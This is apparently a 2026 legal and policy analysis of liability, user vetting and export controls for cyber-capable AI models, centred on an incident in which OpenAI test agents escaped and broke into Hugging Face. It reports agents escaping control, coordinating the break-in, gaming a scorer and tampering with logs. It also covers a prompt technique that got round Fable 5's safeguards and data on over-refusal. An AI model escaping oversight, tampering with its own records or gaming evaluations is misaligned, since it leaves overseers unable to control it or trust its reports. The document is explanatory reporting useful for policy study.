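Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look back at an AI system's behaviour to decide which people to blame. The system's pursuit of a goal would serve as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of how the system interacted with the people who developed, altered, deployed and used it, and divide responsibility among them.

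In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the agents can't be sued. The proposal would let a court examine the human choices that shaped the agents, without making the AI a legal person.

The attack on Hugging Face left plenty of this evidence. The agents divided up the work, waited for one another's signals and noted that their plan was risky. The evidence about safeguards is the most useful, because people decided to run the models without safeguards and gave many agents the same login to the software supply program.

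The evidence about goals is much weaker, and this is the proposal's main problem. An agent's goal is evidence of what a person wanted only if that person gave it the goal. If a user did, prosecutors can rely on the user's instructions and hardly need a proxy. If the agent developed the goal itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they set out to attack Hugging Face, the agent's persistence in pursuing it is not evidence that any employee shared it. Substituting the agent's goal for an employee's intent in a criminal trial would also invite the objection in *Tot v. United States* that there is no rational connection between the proved fact and the presumed one.

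The records may be unreliable as well. Greenblatt reports that agents trying to fool the scorer also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

Training records could be a better link to human choices. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. The company discovered this only in a review after the break-in. If staff had noticed the trend at the time and kept rewarding the cheating, a court would have good evidence of recklessness, though not of a plan to break into Hugging Face.

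### Claims that do not need intent

A negligence claim requires only a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the test after the June alert, or kept it closed after the July outage. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. But agents had exploited another unknown flaw in the same program less than two weeks earlier, which made the second escape easier to foresee.

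Product liability fits this case less well because it mainly concerns products that a company puts on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Product liability would fit better if a customer's agent broke into another business because of a defect in a model OpenAI had sold.

Alston & Bird describe a recent California law under which a defendant generally can't escape civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the claim.

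Clem Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, according to OpenAI (2026). State governments have been more aggressive. Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

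The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims under two state laws. Under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it controlled them. The other law lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, here the alleged danger that the tests pose to internet-connected computers. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

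Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Under the unfair competition law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, whatever the company intended, although a judge may consider wilfulness when setting a penalty. If California argued that the practice was unlawful because it broke a hacking statute, it would probably also have to prove the mental state that statute requires.

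Nuisance has a stricter knowledge requirement. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. This is probably one reason the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and stresses that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. The warnings of May, June and July are much better evidence of that knowledge than of intent.

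*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case has just begun, and no court has tested the allegations.

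### When nobody wanted the break-in

Suppose a locksmith builds a robot that picks locks and tests it in a locked workshop, but the robot gets out and opens the house next door. The locksmith had a dual-use tool but no plan to burgle anyone, so an intent-based rule does not apply. If the locksmith repairs the workshop door badly and runs the same test again, the locksmith is much more to blame for the second escape, but it is still not burglary because the locksmith does not want the robot in the neighbour's house.

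Since July 2026, AI companies can no longer plausibly say that an agent's escape is unimaginable, so a company that repeats OpenAI's mistakes could be reckless. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and recklessness about whether an agent will get into someone else's computer doesn't meet that standard. A prosecutor could charge such a company only under a different kind of law, such as one against recklessly testing dangerous systems or one imposing the duties on developers that members of Congress have proposed.

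## How do AI companies vet users of cyber tools?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models that refuse many hacking requests, and give less restricted versions to security professionals they have vetted. A company has to judge an applicant's intent before granting this access, when it may know little more than their name, employer and account of their work, whereas a court judges intent after the police have found a tool, a plan or a victim.

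### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In April it expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

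OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the model's response to a request depended on the user's access level. In one example, the request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use. With ordinary access, the model declined and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

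The user next asked both models to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, and offered to help the user check systems that they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address, tried it on the practice server and reported that it had broken in. Nothing in the request showed that the address belonged to the user. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so the models answered differently because of what OpenAI had already decided about the customer.

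In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak. The table shows how OpenAI described it in late 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | Intended work | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Reviewing and patching code | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Investigating flaws, malware and break-ins | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models |
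| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research | As above, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says that a few may have it as an exception. On GPT-6.2, the newest general model, an independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same refusals as someone OpenAI has never vetted.

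An organisation's administrator must apply to OpenAI for access. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. It weighs the applicant's identity, intended use and potential to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, along with the risks. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must turn on access for particular staff or projects, and staff who use OpenAI's Codex app must switch it on themselves.

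OpenAI also sets security rules for accounts, because a criminal who fails the checks could steal the login of somebody who passed. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that protect an account even if its owner types the password into a fake website. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the levels on OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. Blue made almost no difference because it removes the automatic filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. OpenAI chose requests that suit Red customers,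 so the test doesn't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

OpenAI has also changed what it blocks even for vetted users. In May, it said trusted access would not unlock credential theft, malware deployment or attacks on other people's systems. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a program that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies, which a thief could use to get into someone's accounts. The three other configurations OpenAI tried refused.

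The current rules keep some safeguards at every level but depend heavily on authorisation. Customers may not use Daybreak with malicious intent, without the system owner's consent, or beyond what the owner allowed. They also may not give their own customers access.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, shows why the company is cautious. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. After the Hugging Face break-in, this training is a necessary addition to customer checks, which do not stop an AI agent from exceeding the customer's instructions.

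### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. It gave the model to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the participants, along with roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's attempt to manage similar risks by verifying many more people.

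Anthropic added 150 organisations to its Project Glasswing cybersecurity program in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). At that point, Anthropic thought no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It then split the model into Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public with filters that block dual-use cyber work, and Claude Mythos 5, which it released to vetted users. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw both for a time in June.

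Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same model with different safeguards. Liu reports this for version 5.1 in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a user's account of applying for access, and it is also true of version 5.2, released in November. Anyone can use Fable to review code or patch known flaws. People whose security work Fable blocks can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

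| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

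Individuals show a passport or other photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work and accepts the terms.

Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also publish information about its services and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. An in-house team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

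Defense members must use multi-factor login and replace their API keys, which let programs connect to the model, every week. From 15 December they can't use API keys at all. Red Team members need devices that the organisation controls, and their staff need background checks. Anthropic also keeps records of members' use to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but this rule catches only criminals who reveal their intent.

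Anthropic also shares Mythos in a way that depends less on judging the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert. The customer cannot prompt the model, so cannot steer it towards writing an attack. The scanner's list of flaws could still help someone who uploaded stolen code, so it matters that Anthropic intends the scanner only for code the customer owns.

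### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started a comparable scheme in September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says that Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, and that more than 650 partners were taking part. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident response and testing teams. They must track what those employees do and may not share or sell the access. Applications go through a Google Cloud account team and the process is written for organisations, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to apply.

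At first, partners received a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code. Shao reports that Google has since offered them the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards. Google has also used the scheme to give defenders a head start. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 29 October that vetted defenders would get Carbon first. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 10 November that Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses. Twelve days is enough to scan some code, but many organisations take longer to install a patch.

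### Proxies for intent

None of these companies can observe what an applicant intends, so they look at facts that are more often true of honest users.

| Proxy | What the companies look at | Who could wrongly pass | Who could wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo document, selfie, company registration | A criminal with no record, or a stand-in | Someone without an accepted document |
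| Employer | Accreditation, certificates, past work | A dishonest employee of a real firm | A student, hobbyist or one-person firm |
| Declared scope | The applicant's description of the work | Anyone who can write a plausible description | A beginner who describes the work badly |
| Ownership of the target | The applicant's assurance that the owner agrees | A tester who lies or goes beyond the permission | A researcher studying a product whose maker ignores emails |
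| Later behaviour | Stored requests, automatic flags, human review | A patient user who splits an attack into harmless-looking parts | A tester whose lawful work looks like an attack |

An identity check gives the police a name if the tool is misused, which deters criminals who would otherwise open a throwaway account, but it doesn't show what the applicant intends to do. Evidence about an employer is better because it shows what the applicant is paid to do. However, a penetration tester with legitimate clients can still use the tool on a former employer's network without permission.

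Some criteria concern risks other than the applicant's own intentions, so an honest company could fail them. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* rules, Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose the capability. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

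Of these facts, ownership of the target comes closest to the legal line between testing and hacking, but it is also the hardest for an AI company to check. Anthropic only requires in-house teams to confirm that they get approval for each test. To verify that approval, the company would need to contact the owner of every system, and a large testing firm may test hundreds of them a year.

Later behaviour is the most informative proxy, and the only one that can reveal a tester who turned to crime after the company approved them. In its 2024 guidance, Irregular recommended looking at how long a user has been a customer and how their requests have changed. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploits is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive research. Irregular also suggested refusing to write exploits for newly published flaws, while allowing them for older flaws that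 most organisations should have patched. Where the evidence is unclear, a company can allow a request and monitor the user, or ask for verification first.

OpenAI's preference for customers whose requests it can see fits this advice. Help Net Security reported in April that the company might limit access to its most permissive models for customers who don't let it retain data, particularly those who use the models through another company's platform.

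### What vetting errors look like at scale

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a scheme, 1 per cent are malicious, and the company's checks stop 90 per cent of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the honest ones. These numbers are invented because the companies' published rules don't include error rates.

| Applicants | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
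| Malicious | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 94,150 | 5,850 | 100,000 |

The checks cut the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 members, but 85 per cent of the people refused are honest. That proportion of mistakes would be intolerable in a criminal court, but a company can accept it because a refused applicant loses some convenience or some work, not their liberty.

The company refuses five and a half honest applicants for each criminal it stops. This is worthwhile if the average criminal would have done more than five and a half times as much damage as the average refused honest applicant would have prevented. Refusals stop less crime and hinder less defensive work if the refused applicants can do nearly as much with an ordinary model.

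The number of honest people refused for each criminal stopped depends heavily on the share of applicants who are malicious, which no company knows. If 0.1 per cent of 100,000 applicants were criminals, checks that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly refused 5 per cent of honest people would stop 90 criminals, admit ten and refuse 4,995 honest people, or about 55 for every criminal stopped.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If they all did, and the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, the number of honest people refused would fall from 4,950 to about 250, and the number of criminals admitted would rise from 100 to 190. A second chance would probably help both groups less than this, because the errors are not independent. A one-person firm that lacks a certificate this week will lack it next week, and Anthropic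 can compare a suspicious second application with the first.

Monitoring could then remove some of the 100 criminals admitted at the first attempt. If it caught 80 of them and wrongly suspended one honest member in a thousand, 20 criminals would remain and 94 honest members would lose access. Monitoring can be more accurate than the initial checks because it covers what people do as well as who they are. But it works only after they have started using the tools, and an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in a day.

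### False claims and wrongful refusals

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had falsely claimed to be employees of a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. This happened before the current vetting schemes existed, so it shows that a stated purpose is weak evidence on its own but does not show how well vetting works.

There is also a little evidence that rules for approved users can fail. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* is security researcher Helton's account of joining Anthropic's scheme. Helton says that approval took a few days and explicitly excluded some malicious programs, but that the model would still produce work in an excluded category. This is one person's experience with an earlier version of the scheme.

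Project Glasswing gives some idea of the benefits. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Those partners were mostly large organisations chosen by Anthropic, so their good record is a poor guide to what to expect from thousands of self-selected applicants.

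There is more evidence of wrongful refusals, though most of it is complaints from frustrated users. In April 2026 Anthropic added filters that scan each request for high-risk cyber content before the model answers. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, described researchers whose projects stopped partway through. If the filter had flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could block even a simple follow-up question, and the researcher had to start again.

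SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April about blocks on apparently harmless material. The filters flagged teaching exercises and sometimes did not recognise exemptions that Anthropic had already granted. AppSec Santa (2026), a security writer's site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code tool refused to discuss a worm that targeted Claude Code.

Thirty complaints are very few for a product with so many users, but most people who meet a refusal never report it. OpenAI's test is better evidence because the company counted the refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for customers who had passed OpenAI's strictest checks, yet it failed to complete nearly 43 per cent of the advanced requests. OpenAI said it trained the successor partly in response to researchers' complaints about these refusals. The successor completed 95 per cent, so it wrongly refused honest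 customers less often, but it was also more useful to any dishonest ones among them.

Anthropic has said since the filters appeared that they would sometimes flag legitimate work. AppSec Santa quotes the company as saying that experience with the filters would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos. In an email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) invited approved users to report suspected mistakes for its staff to review, but said that no approval would unlock ransomware development. Anthropic still warns members in its current rules to expect some blocks on work their tier allows.

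### Small firms and independent researchers

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response to its dual-use capabilities. But O'Shei objects that the scheme favours companies that can afford the compliance work, while much of their software comes from volunteer open-source maintainers. If criminals later get equivalent models, these maintainers will face attacks on their projects without having had the same chance to prepare.

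Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept applications from individuals, and Anthropic specifically mentions open-source maintainers. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, and OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders through *Daybreak*. These credits pay for using a model but do not help a maintainer who lacks the time to fix the flaws it finds.

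The objection is stronger for penetration testers, whose job is to attack systems with permission. A self-employed tester in Britain can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. To get Red Team Access, the tester has to apply as a firm. The route for small firms requires two certified testers, so a one-person firm would need a different credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. It would also have to meet the rules on devices and network controls, and then get separate approval to work for clients.

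Companies make these demands because a legitimate tester with a newly registered company and one laptop is hard to distinguish from a criminal with the same. Checking customers also strengthens the supplier's legal position if one of them commits a crime. But a tester who fails the checks still has clients to serve. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French report, describes how some researchers frustrated by the American companies' restrictions had moved to open models, including Chinese ones. The companies that refused these researchers can no longer monitor their work.

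## When do states ban, license or restrict instead?

Legislatures sometimes ban a tool or require permission to supply it, whatever the holder intends. Bans work best for tools that have few lawful users, are easy to recognise and cause severe harm. Export licences allow more trade than bans but slow down honest suppliers. In June 2026 the US government used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them from every customer for more than two weeks. Governments could not get an open-weight model withdrawn in the same way.

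### Britain's new possession bans

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence aimed at AI systems that generate child sexual abuse images. In England and Wales it will be a crime to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The offence could cover a small file of extra parameters that alters an ordinary image model, or a website that produces the images on request. The maximum sentence is five years.

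The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder meant to make any images. A defendant charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the item was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received it without asking has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect people working to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom. A company that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

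This law bans possession of a tool only if it was made or adapted for creating abuse images. A general image model is not covered, even if somebody could use it to make them. Anyone who retrains the model for that purpose commits the offence, and so does anyone who knowingly keeps the result. Parliament was less strict about tools for faking intimate images. That offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, applies to people who make, adapt or supply such a tool, but not to people who only possess one.

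The Act also targets the electronic devices that thieves use to steal cars, for example by relaying the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside. According to GB News' *Motorists face five years in prison for breaking new driving laws*, the Metropolitan Police estimate that signal jammers play a part in about 60 per cent of car thefts in London. Section 149 makes it an offence to possess an electronic device "in circumstances which give rise to a ..." that somebody will use it in vehicle theft. The same test applies to importing, making, adapting and supplying one.

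Defendants have a defence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* if they did not intend or suspect that the device would be used in a theft. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the police stop someone at two in the morning on a residential street with a relay device in a bag. If the person produces a contract to test a carmaker's locks, the prosecution has to prove that they intended or suspected a theft. Ministers called this a ban, but it is closer to an intent-based rule in which the defendant must produce evidence first and can be guilty for only suspecting a theft. The older offence of going equipped for theft requires proof of a criminal purpose.

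The government originally described a harsher rule. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the minister told MPs that a court could assume the devices were for vehicle theft, because they have "few legitimate uses". The final Act lets the court assume only that the accused possessed a device found on their premises. Some people have lawful reasons to hold one, including police officers, approved security testers and developers of vehicle systems, according to *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, an announcement by NVCRP, a British partnership against vehicle crime.

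The third new ban covers SIM farms, which hold many phone SIM cards and can send scam texts in bulk.

| Item | What the prosecution must prove | What clears the defendant | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of child abuse images | Making, possessing or supplying a thing made or adapted for that use | Proving ignorance without cause for suspicion, an unrequested copy not kept too long, or official or crime-fighting work | 5 years |
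| Electronic device for vehicle theft | Possessing or supplying it in circumstances that arouse reasonable suspicion | Evidence of neither intending nor suspecting a theft, unless the prosecution disproves it | 5 years |
| SIM farm | Possessing or supplying a device that can use five or more SIM cards for calls or texts | Proving a good reason; suppliers must also have checked the buyer and kept a record | A fine |

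Parliament could ban the image generators almost completely because hardly anyone outside law enforcement has a lawful use for one, and because the harm is grave enough to justify convicting a holder who never made an image. SIM farms have many lawful users, including broadcasters, transport operators and freight companies, so Parliament gave them a defence and limited the penalty to a fine. SIM farms are also easy to identify, since a police officer can count the SIM slots. The term "electronic device" covers almost anything with a battery, so the law has to rely on suspicious circumstances, rather than the definition, to limit the offence.

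AI systems that can hack meet the condition about harm but not the others. Thousands of security teams use them lawfully, and the same models also do everyday work such as writing ordinary letters. An officer who found a model on a laptop could not tell how well it hacks without testing it.

A narrower ban is easier to imagine, because the Act lets ministers prohibit further articles, including information in electronic form, that they consider made or adapted for fraud over phone or internet networks. Ministers could use this power against a chatbot sold for writing scam messages, and holders would then have to prove a good reason for having it. The power does not extend to hacking tools in general. None of the three bans took effect when the Act became law, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary from July, still listed the vehicle devices and SIM farms as awaiting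 further steps.

### Export licences for intrusion software

Export control is the main precedent for licensing hacking tools. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 states then coordinated controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The term covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data, change it or run outside instructions. The new controls followed reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They applied to the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself, since the owner of an infected phone would have needed a licence to take the phone abroad.

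Security researchers objected that they exchange this technology every day. A researcher in Boston who explains a working exploit to a software company in Berlin would be exporting controlled technology, and might have to wait weeks for a licence while the flaw remained open. Under American rules, explaining it to a colleague in Boston with a foreign passport can also count as an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in 2015, requiring licences for exports to every country except Canada, it received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. The United States then went back to the other members to renegotiate.

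In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The researcher in Boston can now send the exploit to Berlin without a licence, because the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw. The exemption does not cover selling the same exploit to a broker who supplies intelligence agencies.

The American rule took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports of these products without a licence, but not to government customers in many countries or to most private customers in countries such as China and Russia. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's authorisation. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the belief needed to convict a supplier under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act.

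The 2017 and 2022 changes addressed much of the researchers' complaint by making the licence requirement depend on purpose. A large gap remains because US export controls generally do not apply to published software. A company that sells an attack program to one foreign customer may need a licence, but a person who posts an equivalent program online for free may not need one.

### The executive order of June 2026

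On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners, and help choose those partners.

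The same section includes a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order creates, not powers under other laws. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left out the words "in this section", which made the disclaimer look broader than it was.

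Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, under the existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It applies criminal law to users of AI and adds nothing about suppliers. It could lead to more prosecutions like those in Japan.

Critics doubted that the framework was entirely voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered, and developers cannot opt out of the assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out there that a company does not choose to receive the label. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies. Keeping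 the tests secret makes sense, since developers could use a published list of hacking tasks to train their models to pass or fail it, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. British researchers can read section 3A, though they complain that they cannot tell what "likely" means in it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

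The US government's directive to suspend access reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

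Anthropic objected that the method worked only narrowly, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other companies could check it by running the same prompts. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. The directive may still have made sense as a precaution if officials feared that a bypass for simple flaws would lead to one for serious attacks.

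The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for that fear. But Commerce applied the rule to every foreign person in the world, and the firm found no precedent for this.

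The central legal question was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Since 2009 Commerce had advised in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that the department lacks that power now. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because Congress members sometimes propose bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

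Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might have defended itself. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users never see its parameters, but a rival laboratory could send millions of prompts and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that a program's source code can likewise be reconstructed, with effort, from the version customers run, and that the regulations expressly exclude that version from the rule on foreigners in the United States.

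Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose view the essay discusses, suggested that each answer from a model could be controlled technology if it helps someone develop a controlled item. This theory fits the danger better, since a detailed explanation of how to build an exploit may already fall under the intrusion-software controls, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the theory would justify controls on particular answers, while the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and named no controlled item that they helped to develop.

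Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but no court decided the matter. Three days later Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The department had found appropriate safeguards against the models reaching the wrong users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back before Fable, the public one, which suggests that officials trusted a list of approved users more than Fable's safeguards.

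Commerce withdrew the remaining requirement on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce's reading of its powers is still untested, so the department could use it against another company.

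To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. This is close to the preclearance that the executive order disclaimed, but the promise does not let officials refuse a release.

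In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers and raised questions for other AI developers. Under a licensing system with published criteria, Anthropic would have known in advance which results would stop a release, and would have had somewhere to appeal.

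### Three bills in Congress

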